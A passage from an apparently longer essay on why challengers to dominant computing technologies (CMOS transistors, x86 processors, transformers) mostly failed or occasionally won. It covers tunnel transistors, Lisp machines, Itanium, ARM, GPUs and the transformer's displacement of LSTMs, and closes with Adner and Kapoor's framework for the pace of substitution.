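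Experiments have confirmed this many times. Woo Young Choi and colleagues reached 52.8 millivolts with a silicon device in 2007. In 2021, another group made a tunnel transistor and a conventional one side by side, using nearly standard silicon processes. The tunnel transistor needed 43 millivolts, compared with 62 for the conventional one.

It is hard to get enough current at the same time, and a weak current takes longer to charge the next gate. The steepest device in Chen and colleagues' survey, made of indium selenide and silicon, needed only 6.4 millivolts at its best point and 30 on average. But it carried just 0.3 microamperes per micrometer of width, compared with roughly 1,000 for a modern silicon transistor.

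Shao, Pala and colleagues (2024), in *Scaled vertical-nanowire heterojunction tunnelling transistors with extreme quantum confinement*, made the most impressive attempt to get both. Their transistors, made of gallium antimonide and indium arsenide wires 6 nanometers thick, carried 300 microamperes per micrometer at 0.3 volts and beat the 60-millivolt limit. With the same capacitance, switching at 0.3 volts instead of 0.7 would take 18% of the energy. The time to charge a capacitance $C$ to a voltage $V$ is roughly $CV/I$, where $I$ is the current, so their transistor would take about 1.4 times as long to switch as the silicon transistor.

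This is a strong result for individual devices, but variation is again the obstacle. A one-nanometer difference can change how a transistor behaves, according to MIT EECS's *Nanoscale transistors could enable more efficient electronics*, and the researchers have yet to make the transistors uniform across a chip. The p-type versions also lag behind the n-type ones. A replacement for CMOS needs both, because a gate without a good complementary pair loses the low idle power that made CMOS attractive.

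### Spin devices and the benchmarks

Spin devices represent a bit by the direction a tiny magnet points. A magnet keeps its direction when the power is off, so a chip made of them could shut down and resume instantly. Some designs also need fewer parts, because a majority gate, which outputs whatever value most of its inputs have, can replace several transistors.

The US chip industry's Nanoelectronics Research Initiative needed a common test to compare so many candidates. *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (Nikonov and Young, 2013) estimated how quickly and efficiently 13 alternatives would add two 32-bit numbers. Nikonov and Young, who both worked at Intel, compared the alternatives with the CMOS that an industry roadmap predicted for 2018. The last column below gives the number of additions per second per square centimeter, in units of $10^{15}$,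 when heat is limited to 10 watts per square centimeter.

| Device | Time per addition (picoseconds) | Energy (femtojoules) | Additions within the heat limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast CMOS | 84 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Low-voltage CMOS | 31,331 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Tunnel transistor (two materials) | 138 | 0.59 | 8.64 |
| Graphene junction | 110 | 15.49 | 0.65 |
| Spin wave device | 12,084 | 0.26 | 3.99 |
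| All-spin logic | 26,261 | 20.78 | 0.48 |

No alternative was faster than CMOS at a single addition. Under a heat limit of 10 watts per square centimeter, only the tunnel transistor beat CMOS, performing about twice as many additions. At its full rate, CMOS would produce 46.5 watts per square centimeter, so it had to run at about a fifth of that rate. With a limit above roughly 21 watts, CMOS would perform more additions than the tunnel transistor. Nikonov and Young describe the limit as somewhat arbitrary, and their comparison left out long wires and other parts of the chip.

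The spin wave device does well for a different reason. It takes 144 times as long as CMOS to do one addition, but its adder occupies a thirtieth of the area and uses about a tenth of the energy. A chip could therefore do many additions at the same time. That would not help a program that needs each result before it can start the next step.

These estimates are optimistic about the challengers. Nikonov and Young assumed that every device would work as intended and left out manufacturing difficulty, the problem that had defeated the Josephson program. They also thought it presumptuous to expect accuracy better than a factor of two, which is about the size of the tunnel transistor's lead. However, the adder comparison doesn't count magnetic devices' ability to keep their state without power.

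Later rounds did not find a clear successor. In *Benchmarking of Beyond-CMOS Exploratory Devices for Logic Integrated Circuits* (2015), Nikonov and Young again ranked tunnel transistors as the leading low-power option and concluded that magnets switch too slowly. In *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017), Pan and Naeemi used more realistic models, which reduced the graphene junction's ratio of on-current to off-current by a factor of ten. They also dropped five of the 13 earlier alternatives because those devices were uncompetitive and few people still worked on them.

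The alternatives did better when Pan and Naeemi changed the circuit to suit them. When every stage of the adder worked on a different calculation at once, most of the electronic alternatives and three spin devices had higher throughput than fast CMOS. Spin devices also did well in a simple neural network that recalled stored patterns, because a single magnet could add up a neuron's inputs. This supports the hope that a new device could succeed in a new kind of computer, but it also makes replacement harder, because customers would have to adopt new circuits and software along with the device.

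### A processor three atoms thick

Two-dimensional materials are the most active current challenger to silicon. A single layer of molybdenum disulfide, for example, is a semiconductor only three atoms thick, so a gate can control the whole channel even in a very short transistor. In April 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported RV32-WUJI, a 32-bit processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. The previous record for a two-dimensional material was 115 transistors, according to China Daily's *Fudan team develops new kind of chips* (2025).

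Like RV16X-Nano, the processor runs RISC-V instructions, so it is a real computer rather than a demonstration of single switches. It is also extremely slow. A signal needs up to 171 microseconds to get through its longest path, a chain of 17 gates, which would limit the clock to about 5.8 kHz, while ordinary silicon processors run at several gigahertz. At a clock speed of 1 kHz, it draws 0.43 milliwatts, or 0.43 microjoules per cycle.

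The low total power is therefore no evidence of efficiency. The gates also use an n-type load transistor where CMOS uses a p-type transistor. These gates draw current whenever their output is low, even when they aren't switching, so idle gates probably use much of the power.

The researchers reported a manufacturing yield of 99.77%. If that is the chance that a single gate works, a circuit of 1,000 gates would work about 10% of the time and one of 10,000 gates almost never. Mass production would need much better uniformity, as it would for nanotubes. Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) reports that the researchers are interested in emerging fields such as edge computing, where small devices process data locally. Edge computing is a more plausible first market than data centers.

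### Where the challengers found a use

Several of these technologies succeeded outside general-purpose logic. Gallium arsenide was already well established in radio amplifiers by 1985, and phones still use it to amplify the signals they transmit. An amplifier needs only a few transistors, so a manufacturer can accept expensive material and lower yields in return for speed.

Josephson junctions became the basis of very sensitive magnetic sensors called SQUIDs, which doctors, astronomers and navies use. The sensitivity that made the junctions hard to mass-produce as switches is an advantage in a sensor. The junctions are also the main component of many quantum computers. Magnetic tunnel junctions, a component of many spin devices, are now sold in memory chips that keep their data without power. A memory cell doesn't have to drive the next cell, so it doesn't need the gain that logic requires.

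In 2013, Nikonov and Young guessed that future chips would still consist mostly of CMOS, with a few other devices for specialized functions.

### Whether CMOS is still the same technology

CMOS changed a great deal while its rivals were in development. Around 2003, Intel began to stretch or squeeze the silicon crystal in the transistor's channel so that charges could move through it more easily, a technique called strained silicon.

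The next major change was to the insulator between gate and channel. Chipmakers had thinned it to about 1.2 nanometers, and electrons were tunneling through. A gate's control over the channel depends on $\kappa/d$, where $d$ is the insulator's thickness and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a $\kappa$ of 3.9, while hafnium-based materials reach about 20. A hafnium-based layer can therefore be about five times as thick with the same control and much less leakage. Intel introduced these "high-k" insulators in 2007, together with metal gates in place of silicon ones.

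The transistor's shape also changed. Transistors with a raised fin for a channel reached the market in 2012, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Slashing power consumption with tunnel FETs*. The gate covers three sides of the fin, which gives it better control than a flat gate on top. Samsung began producing gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate completely surrounds thin sheets of silicon, in 2022, and Intel and TSMC followed in 2025. None of these changes gets transistors below the 60-millivolt limit, but they bring them closer to it and allow more of them on a chip.

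A manufacturing engineer could reasonably call this a series of replacements. Makers of leading chips replaced the flat transistor with the fin, and are now replacing the fin with gate-all-around. Even silicon dioxide, one of Keyes's main reasons for preferring silicon to germanium, is no longer the main insulator in the transistor's gate. For a circuit designer, however, the technology is the same, because a logic gate still consists of complementary silicon transistors that connect its output to the supply or to ground.

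These changes succeeded where the rivals failed, partly because chipmakers could introduce them one at a time in existing factories and keep most of their design methods. Hybrids such as Kimi K3 have a similar advantage, so they are more like a change to the silicon transistor, such as the fin, than an attempt to replace it, such as the Josephson junction.

Two-dimensional materials could eventually take the same route. If a chipmaker replaced the silicon sheets in a gate-all-around transistor with molybdenum disulfide and found a good p-type material to pair with it, the channel would no longer be silicon. But the circuits would still use complementary pairs of transistors, and the industry would probably still call them CMOS.

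## Attempts to replace the dominant processor designs

A chipmaker can change its transistors without anyone rewriting a program, but changing the processor's design is harder. Every processor has an instruction set, the list of basic operations its programs can use, and a program compiled for one instruction set won't run directly on another. A challenger with a new instruction set, or a new way of organizing the whole computer, therefore needs new software as well as new chips. Several well-funded attempts failed between the 1980s and the 2000s. Each may have failed because the idea was worse than it looked, the incumbent improved faster, or the software was missing. Usually more than one of these was true, and the people involved still disagree about which mattered most.

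### Lisp machines

Lisp is a programming language from the late 1950s that most American AI researchers still used in the early 1980s. It represents everything, including programs, as lists, and a programmer doesn't have to declare whether a value will be a number, a piece of text or another list. That is convenient for experiments, but an ordinary processor needs extra instructions to check what each value is. It also has to keep finding and freeing memory the program no longer uses, a task called garbage collection.

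In 1974, researchers at MIT began building a computer specifically for Lisp. In *Symbolics, Inc*, MIT students Graylin, Kjolaas and two others describe two problems with the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories. Its 18-bit addresses could reach only $2^{18}=262{,}144$ words of memory, about 1.2 MB, and its compiled Lisp programs were bulky. A short factorial program took 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, compared with 10 instructions and 160 bits on the MIT machine.

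The main idea in the hardware was to tag data. In the original design, four bits of every 32-bit word recorded the type of data in the other 28. The processor could check the tags while adding two values and switch to a slower routine if either was not an ordinary integer. Special instructions also sped up garbage collection.

Symbolics, founded in 1980 and staffed largely by MIT researchers, became the leading manufacturer of Lisp machines. In 1986 it had 58% of a market worth about $200 million a year. Its product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. By then customers had installed only about 7,000 Lisp machines of all makes. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

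Symbolics lost ground mainly because conventional computers improved. In 1988, a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun workstation that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000 and could do many other jobs. Symbolics co-founder Weinreb recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that new techniques had made Lisp run nearly as well on ordinary chips as on specialized ones. Sun could also buy ever faster processors from large chipmakers, and Symbolics could not keep up with those chipmakers.

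Symbolics had given up an early chance to join this trend in 1983, when it laid off a group of programmers working on a Lisp for ordinary computers. They helped found Lucid, which supplied Lisp to Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard. In his talk *AI*, Gabriel (2024), another of Lucid's founders, recalls that ordinary computers had plenty of competent versions of Lisp by 1987.

A shortage of software also hurt Symbolics. Developers could move Unix programs fairly easily from one maker's workstation to another's, but not to a Symbolics machine. Weinreb says that only one outside company, the design-software firm ICAD, ever built a product that ran exclusively on Symbolics hardware. Symbolics wrote its own operating system, email program and much else, and built its own monitors. For years it refused to sell its admired software without the expensive machine.

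The idea itself may not have been worse. In *The Lisp Machine*, Withington (1991) argued that the market was too small to pay for the latest manufacturing methods, which kept Lisp chips a few generations behind. He said they still matched or beat the newest general-purpose processors at running Lisp. Withington worked for Symbolics and gave no benchmark figures, but if he was right, the design was good and the company lost because it lacked scale.

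Graylin and colleagues put more blame on management, which let the research department set the company's direction. Weinreb largely agrees about the management but thinks Graylin and colleagues should have asked why Sun had so many applications, and why Apollo, another workstation maker, also failed. They also disagree about who bought the machines. Graylin and colleagues emphasize researchers funded by the US missile-defense program known as Star Wars. Weinreb doubts this, though he agrees that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for many of the machines. Either way, demand would have fallen when enthusiasm for AI collapsed around 1988.

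### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 the Japanese government tried something similar on a larger scale with the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build parallel computers for logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by making deductions from them. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cleo's, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can deduce that Ann is Cleo's grandparent. Many such deductions don't depend on one another, so the researchers hoped that logic programs would be easy to run on many processors at once.

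Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed for 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second, at a time when the best systems for Prolog, the main logic programming language, reached about 40,000. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, report that the project achieved 150 million, about 3,750 times as fast. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

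The project met its speed target but failed to change how people build computers. Feigenbaum and Shrobe write that its applications never got beyond demonstrations. The Japanese computer companies that had lent staff to the project became disenchanted, partly because it relied entirely on a programming language outside the mainstream.

Outside experts who evaluated the FGCS project in June 1992 were divided. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, believed that special hardware helped with logic, but that general-purpose machines improved enough during its development to cancel the advantage. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, found the applications very good but thought that similar ones existed on ordinary computers. Another report, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, suggested that too much effort had gone into hardware and operating systems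 and too little into applications.

Tärnlund, a computer scientist at Uppsala University, was far more positive. His *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* called the outcome "a superb result" and ranked the work with the best in the world. He was judging the project as research, and it did produce new programming languages and methods, but it clearly failed to replace ordinary computers.

Part of the project's trouble came from combining logic programming with parallel hardware. Prolog can go back and try another rule when its first choice fails. Coordinating this across many processors is difficult, so the project's own language, KL1, did not go back once it had chosen a rule. This made parallel programs practical but removed much of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive.

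### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis, also from MIT, wanted parallel hardware for AI that wasn't tied to one programming language. His company, Thinking Machines, released the first Connection Machine in 1986. It had up to 65,536 simple processors that each worked on one bit at a time. A central controller sent every processor the same instruction, and each applied it to its own data. The processors sat on 4,096 chips, each with direct links to 12 others, so a message needed at most 12 hops.

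This design suited tasks such as image processing, where each point in a picture could have its own processor, but worked much less well for programs with many special cases. If each of four treatments applied to a different quarter of the points, the machine had to carry them out one after another, with three quarters of its processors idle each time.

A general limit on parallel computers also worried critics. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, had pointed out in 1967 that some steps in a program have to happen in order. If these take up a share $s$ of the work, $N$ processors can speed up the program by at most

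$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/N}.$$

If 5% of a program's work must run serially, even 65,536 processors make it only 20 times as fast as one processor would. The program can reach half of the machine's full speed only if the serial share is no more than about 0.0015%.

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in 1988 that people use larger computers for larger problems, in which the sequential part is often a smaller share of the work. His group had made three scientific programs run more than 1,000 times as fast on 1,024 processors by enlarging the problems along with the machine. Gustafson was right about many simulations, but his results helped a customer less if an existing program had a fixed amount of work to do.

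Thinking Machines found that the customers who could afford its Connection Machine were scientists. The first model had no hardware for the floating-point arithmetic that simulations need, so the company added it in 1987. The improved model reached 2.5 billion of these operations per second, but the company sold only about 70 machines, and buyers had to rewrite their programs to use them. In 1991 it replaced its one-bit processors with Sun's standard design, which workstation sales were helping to improve, and in 1994 it filed for bankruptcy.

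The design therefore failed more because microprocessors were improving quickly and it lacked software than because the idea was bad. Today's graphics processors also apply one instruction to many pieces of data, but they had a large market in video games from the start.

### Dataflow computers

Dataflow machines were meant to find parallelism without the programmer's help. An ordinary program lists instructions in a fixed order, but a dataflow computer runs each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready. To calculate $(a+b)\times(c-d)$, the machine can do the addition and the subtraction at the same time, then multiply the results. Jack Dennis and colleagues at MIT developed the approach in the 1970s, and a group at the University of Manchester had a working prototype in 1981.

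The difficulty was keeping track of intermediate results. Each one traveled through the machine as a labeled packet, and the hardware had to match it with its partner before the next instruction could start. Matching the inputs to an addition could take as much work as the addition itself. Large tables were also awkward, because the languages written for these machines generally didn't let a program overwrite a value, in case another instruction still needed it. Changing one entry in a table of a million could mean copying the whole table, unless the compiler could prove that this was unnecessary.

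Dataflow really was the worse design when applied to every instruction, but it worked much better on a small scale. In 1985, Yale Patt and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a processor that would run ordinary programs but apply dataflow to a limited window of upcoming instructions. Intel's Pentium Pro did this in 1995 with a window of 40 internal operations. Users got some of the benefit of dataflow without rewriting their programs, much as transformers got some of the savings of rival designs through sparse attention.

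### Itanium and the 64-bit extension of x86

Out-of-order execution, in which a chip reorders instructions as it runs them, requires complicated hardware. A chip that starts four instructions at once has to check six pairs to see whether one instruction depends on the other, and a chip that starts eight has to check 28. In the 1990s, Hewlett-Packard and Intel decided to leave this work to the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into processor instructions. A compiler can examine much more of the program than a chip can, and it only has to do the work once.

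The Itanium instruction set packed three 41-bit instructions into each 128-bit bundle. The remaining five bits indicated the kinds of instruction in the bundle and where a group of independent instructions ended, so the chip could run the instructions in the order given. Itanium had 128 general-purpose registers, which are small storage locations for the numbers a processor is working on. Programmers could use eight on Intel's existing x86 chips.

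The early evidence for this plan seems to have been thin. Bob Colwell, who led the design of the Pentium Pro, recalled in an oral history that a colleague had forecast Itanium's performance from 30 lines of code, which he had translated by hand because there was no compiler yet. Colwell worked on a competing project within Intel, so he was not a neutral witness.

Itanium's main weakness was that a compiler can't predict how long every instruction will take. Reading a number takes a few clock cycles if it is in the fast memory on the chip, but can take more than 100 if it is not. When an Itanium instruction needed a number that hadn't arrived, all the instructions behind it had to wait, while an out-of-order processor could work on later instructions in the meantime. Itanium did well on scientific programs with long, regular loops, where a compiler can schedule instructions in advance, and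 much less well on ordinary business software.

In 1997 the market research firm IDC forecast that sales of Itanium systems would reach $38 billion a year by 2001. The first chip didn't ship until June 2001, and manufacturers sold only a few thousand machines with it. Later versions were better, but Gartner, another research firm, counted about 55,000 Itanium servers sold in 2007, compared with 8.4 million x86 servers.

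Itanium also ran existing x86 programs slowly, so customers gained little until they had new versions of their software. AMD, Intel's smaller rival, extended x86 instead. Programs with 32-bit addresses can use only $2^{32}$ bytes of memory, or 4 GB. AMD widened addresses and registers to 64 bits and doubled the number of general-purpose registers to 16. An extra byte in front of an instruction gave access to the new features. Existing 32-bit programs ran at full speed beside the new ones, so a company could buy AMD's Opteron for the software it had and move to 64 bits one program at a time.

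AMD released the Opteron in April 2003, and Intel announced its own compatible 64-bit x86 extension less than a year later. Itanium survived mainly because Hewlett-Packard had built its high-end servers around it. Court documents later showed that Hewlett-Packard had agreed to pay Intel about $690 million to keep the chips in production. Intel stopped taking orders for Itanium in January 2020.

People still disagree about whether Itanium's design could have worked. The computer scientist Donald Knuth said in 2008 that the compilers it depended on had proved basically impossible to write. Its defenders point to its strong scientific results and blame the delays. Both explanations are partly true, but even a good compiler would not have removed the need to replace existing programs. Itanium never displaced x86, but it did displace some of x86's rivals, because several companies expected it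 to win and cut back or abandoned their own high-end processors.

### RISC and the absorption of its advantages

Those abandoned processors mostly followed another approach, RISC, or reduced instruction set computing. In the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers at IBM, Berkeley and Stanford argued that processors should have simple instructions of uniform length. The time a program takes is

$$\text{instructions}\times\text{cycles per instruction}\times\text{time per cycle}.$$

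Simple instructions increase the number of instructions a program needs but can reduce the number of cycles each one takes by much more. In 1991, Dileep Bhandarkar and Douglas Clark of the computer maker DEC compared a RISC processor from MIPS with DEC's own VAX, which had similar hardware but complex instructions. The MIPS chip needed about twice as many instructions but only about a sixth as many cycles for each, so it was 2.7 times as fast per cycle on average.

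RISC was the better idea, and the evidence for it was unusually good. But x86 had far more software, and Intel sold so many chips that it could spend more on improving them. Intel's Pentium Pro translated each x86 instruction into one or more simple internal operations and ran these out of order. For instance, it split an instruction that adds a register to a number in memory into separate load, add and store operations. A smaller company, NexGen, had released an x86 chip with this kind of translation in 1994. At its release, the Pentium Pro rivaled the fastest RISC chips on whole-number arithmetic but remained behind on floating-point arithmetic.

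Translation uses some transistors and power, but this mattered less as chips grew. A translator with a million transistors would make up 18% of a processor with 5.5 million, the size of the Pentium Pro, but only 0.1% of one with a billion. RISC makers also couldn't match the software available for x86. Microsoft offered versions of Windows NT for several RISC processors in the 1990s, but few software companies adapted their programs to run on them.

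Whether RISC lost depends on whether the technology is taken to be a processor's internal design or its instruction set. RISC's supporters can say that x86 survived by adopting RISC internally, but programmers and customers still used x86, and Intel kept the market. The same argument now applies to hybrid AI architectures such as Kimi K3.

### ARM's route through phones

One RISC design did eventually take markets from x86. Acorn, a British maker of home computers, produced the first ARM chip in 1985 with about 25,000 transistors, less than a tenth as many as Intel's 80386, introduced the same year. The ARM chip used very little power. The company that took over the design in 1990, now called Arm, licensed it to other manufacturers, which could combine it with their own circuits on one chip.

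Mobile phones needed low-power processors and had no library of x86 programs to preserve. Intel turned down the chance to supply the first iPhone. Its former chief executive Paul Otellini said in 2013 that Apple's offer was below Intel's forecast cost, and that sales turned out to be 100 times what anyone had expected. Enormous phone sales then paid for better ARM chips and a great deal of software, as PC sales had done for x86.

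ARM came back to computers with those advantages. When Apple began moving its Macs to ARM in 2020, it included a program that translated existing x86 software, and its new chips were fast enough to run many translated programs well. Amazon had introduced its own ARM server chip in 2018. Cloud companies could switch comparatively easily because they control much of their own software, and developers can recompile open-source programs such as Linux.

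Nearly all smartphones now use ARM processors, but most PCs and servers still use x86. Apple had 9.2% of worldwide PC shipments in 2025, all of them ARM machines, and some Windows laptops also use ARM. IDC forecast that ARM would account for about 21% of server shipments that year. Arm predicted that close to half of the computing power shipped to the largest cloud companies would use its designs, but that covers a narrower group of customers than IDC's forecast.

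The simplicity of ARM's instructions probably does not explain its success. In 2013, Emily Blem and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin compared ARM and x86 chips and concluded that differences in power and speed came from how engineers had designed each chip, not from the instruction set. If so, ARM's low price, its licensing and a market without old software mattered more. Even with these advantages, ARM took 35 years to get from its first chip to the Mac. A rival to the transformer could similarly start on phones, but it would have to earn enough there to pay for much larger models.

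## Cases in which the dominant technology did fall, and how far the comparison reaches

The failed challengers to silicon and x86 make dominant technologies look safer than they are. CMOS and the transformer both started as challengers and won. Ordinary microprocessors also took over supercomputing, and GPUs took over the training of neural networks.

### CMOS over bipolar transistors

Until the early 1990s, IBM built its mainframes, the large computers that banks and airlines rely on, from bipolar transistors. These switched faster than CMOS transistors but used much more power and needed water cooling. Each processor in IBM's first large CMOS mainframes, released in 1994, ran about 20 million instructions per second, compared with about 60 million for a bipolar processor, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable.

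IBM chose the slower chips mainly to save money. One bipolar processor consisted of hundreds of small chips in four water-cooled modules, while ten of the later CMOS processors fit on a ceramic module the size of a bathroom tile. Manufacturing cost about a tenth as much, and IBM could now make mainframe chips in the same factories as its PC and workstation chips. Customers who needed more speed could connect up to 32 machines.

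CMOS was also improving faster. Helmut Schettler, who was responsible for IBM's CMOS chip design in Germany, said that speed could double every two years with CMOS but had doubled only every five with bipolar transistors. At those rates, CMOS would catch up after $t$ years, where

$$20\cdot2^{t/2}=60\cdot2^{t/5},\qquad t=\frac{\log_2 3}{1/2-1/5}\approx5.3,$$

which means 1999. It happened slightly sooner. Slegel and Averill (1999), engineers at IBM, report that the G4 system of 1997 equaled the company's last bipolar mainframe and that the G5 more than doubled the G4's performance a year later. With the G4, IBM announced the end of its bipolar development, according to Nextgov's *IBM rolls out new CMOS products* (1997).

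Hitachi stayed with the older bipolar technology and raised its processors' speed to 120 MIPS. Its share of the mainframe market grew from 7% to 22% in 1996, but half of the System/390 servers IBM sold that year already used CMOS. Tech Monitor reports that IBM's faster CMOS processor, the G5, which ran at about 150 MIPS, then matched or beat Hitachi's. Hitachi's growing sales therefore did not show that bipolar mainframes would last.

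### Microprocessors over vector supercomputers

A vector computer applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, which suits scientific simulations. The Cray-1 of 1976 made the design famous. By 1983, researchers at Caltech had linked 64 microprocessors in a machine called the Cosmic Cube. *Supercomputers The Amazing Race* (Bell, 2015) credits it with 50 times the Cray-1's performance per dollar.

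In October 1989, Eugene Brooks of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory predicted in an online discussion that "killer micros" would take over and that future supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of ordinary microprocessors. McCalpin (1989), in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, objected that some of his own programs ran over 100 times as fast on a vector machine as on a 25 MHz microprocessor. The main difference was memory bandwidth. A processor adding two lists of 64-bit numbers at full speed has to read 16 bytes and write 8 in every clock cycle, and chipmakers had little reason to build that much bandwidth into a mass-market part. Eric Raymond replied that "speed goes where the volume market is" and cited gallium arsenide and Lisp machines as earlier technologies that had lost out in this way.

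Brooks was right about the outcome. In 1993, Cray Research had built 205 of the 500 systems on the first TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, according to HPCwire's *A Decade and a Half of the TOP500* (2008). *Market Penetration by Technology and Architecture* reports that massively parallel machines outnumbered vector machines on the list by 1994. Clusters, which connect many ordinary computers through a network, came later but spread even faster. *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005) counted 7 clusters on the November 1999 list and 294 five years later. For suitable programs, clusters offered roughly ten times as much performance for the money.

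McCalpin had also warned that software for such machines was immature. Programmers had to rewrite many applications so that processors could exchange messages, and Strohmaier and colleagues report that most users still found the tools inadequate in 2005. Vector machines, meanwhile, had not reached their limit in raw speed. Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine that cost about $500 million including its building, became the world's fastest computer in 2002.

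### GPUs over CPUs for neural networks

The video game market had already paid for the development of GPUs, an advantage that most challengers lack. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers use its GPUs for general calculations. Two years later, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford trained a type of neural network up to 70 times as fast on a GPU as on a dual-core CPU.

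Intel disputed such figures. In 2010, its researchers carefully tuned 14 computing tasks for both kinds of chip and found the GPU only 2.5 times as fast on average. Intel had a stake in the result, but many earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned CPU programs. The tasks also covered much more than neural networks.

The decisive demonstration came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. On two CPUs, it would have taken about two weeks by Intel's ratio of GPU to CPU speed, or over a year by the Stanford ratio.

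Within a few years, nearly everyone training large neural networks used GPUs or similar chips instead of CPUs, and this kind of work happened to become enormously valuable. CPUs still handle the rest of computing, and even a server full of GPUs needs them to run its operating system and supply data.

### The transformer over the LSTM

From the start, the transformer performed better than its rivals and took less computation to train. The table shows the results that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. GNMT was Google's translation system, built from LSTMs, and an ensemble combines several trained copies of a model. BLEU scores measure translation quality, and higher is better.

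| Model | English to German | English to French | Training operations (German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | $1.8\times10^{20}$ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |

The small transformer beat the single LSTM system at translating into German, with a seventh of the computation. It did worse than the LSTM system at translating into French, where only the large transformer beat it.

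LSTMs still had some room to improve. In 2018, Mia Xu Chen and colleagues at Google added several techniques developed for rival designs to a recurrent translation model, which then slightly outscored the transformer in both languages tested. A hybrid of the two designs scored higher still. Google Translate adopted such a hybrid, which used a transformer to encode the sentence and a recurrent network to generate the translation, and Google described it publicly in 2020. Researchers switched to transformers faster. ELMo, a leading language model in early 2018, used LSTMs, but OpenAI's first GPT that June and Google's BERT in October were transformers.

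LSTMs could keep up in translation in 2018 but not at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how many times as much computation an LSTM needs to match a transformer's loss. In their experiments the ratio rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Extrapolating this trend gives a ratio of about 77 at the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 and 352 at the 2023 level. Better balancing of model size and training data, which developers learned in 2022, multiplies the 2023 figure by 3.7, to about 1,300.

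By their estimate, the advantage of current transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as budgets grow 4.1-fold. The ratio is therefore roughly proportional to compute raised to the power

$$\frac{\ln 1.63}{\ln 4.1}\approx0.35,$$

so ten times as much compute slightly more than doubles the transformer's lead. This is the better slope that Kaiser demands of any successor. By contrast, the changes made to transformers after 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested had almost no effect on the slope.

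The exact multiples are uncertain because the largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and the 2023 figure extends the trend far beyond that size. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more thorough tuning could have helped the LSTM. But OpenAI's 2020 comparison of the two designs also favored the transformer. No purely recurrent rival, including xLSTM, has yet shown a comparable advantage over the transformer.

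### Adner and Kapoor's framework

The four replacements took very different amounts of time. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) explain such differences by the supporting products and infrastructure each technology depends on. Even an excellent electric car is of limited use without charging stations, and gasoline cars can keep improving while those are built. Replacement should therefore be fast when the new technology needs little new support and the incumbent has little room to improve.

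They tested this on ten generations of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating called resist. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

$$k_1\frac{\lambda}{NA},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ depends on the lens, and $k_1$ depends largely on the mask and resist. A newcomer usually offered a shorter wavelength, but makers of the older machines could respond with a larger lens or a better mask.

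Adner and Kapoor rated each newcomer's needs by counting trade-journal articles about problems with its mask and resist. They rated the incumbent's room to improve by how much its best machines improved after the newcomer arrived. The last column shows how many years each newcomer took to overtake the incumbent in annual market share.

| Newcomer's needs | Incumbent's room | Adner and Kapoor's name | Years to overtake |
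|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Creative destruction | 2, 2, 4, 5 |
| Low | High | Robust coexistence | 7 |
| High | Low | Resilience illusion | never, never |
| High | High | Robust resilience | 11, 11, never |

One of the 11-year cases shows both forces. Machines using 248-nanometer light went on sale in 1988, but existing resists could not absorb enough of that light, and chemists needed years to develop a new kind. Meanwhile, a new type of mask let the older 365-nanometer machines print features of 350 nanometers instead of 500.

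The results fit the framework well, with one exception. When the newcomer still needs a lot of work and the incumbent has little room to improve, the framework predicts a long delay and then a sudden takeover. In both such cases, a third technology overtook the incumbent before the newcomer was ready.

The framework has two larger problems as a forecasting tool. The incumbent's room to improve is measured by how much it did improve, so it is known only afterward. Every newcomer in the study could also print finer features than the incumbent when the newcomer went on sale. The framework therefore helps estimate how long a better technology will take to win, but not whether a given technology is better.

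### Where the computing cases and the transformer's rivals fit

The table applies the framework to the contests in computing. The ratings are judgments, and those for past contests benefit from hindsight.

| Contest | Newcomer's needs | Incumbent's room | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and CPUs, for neural networks | Low: chips and CUDA already existed | Low for large matrix multiplications | Creative destruction |
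| Transformer and LSTM | Low: same chips, data and software | Low: training ran in sequence | Creative destruction |
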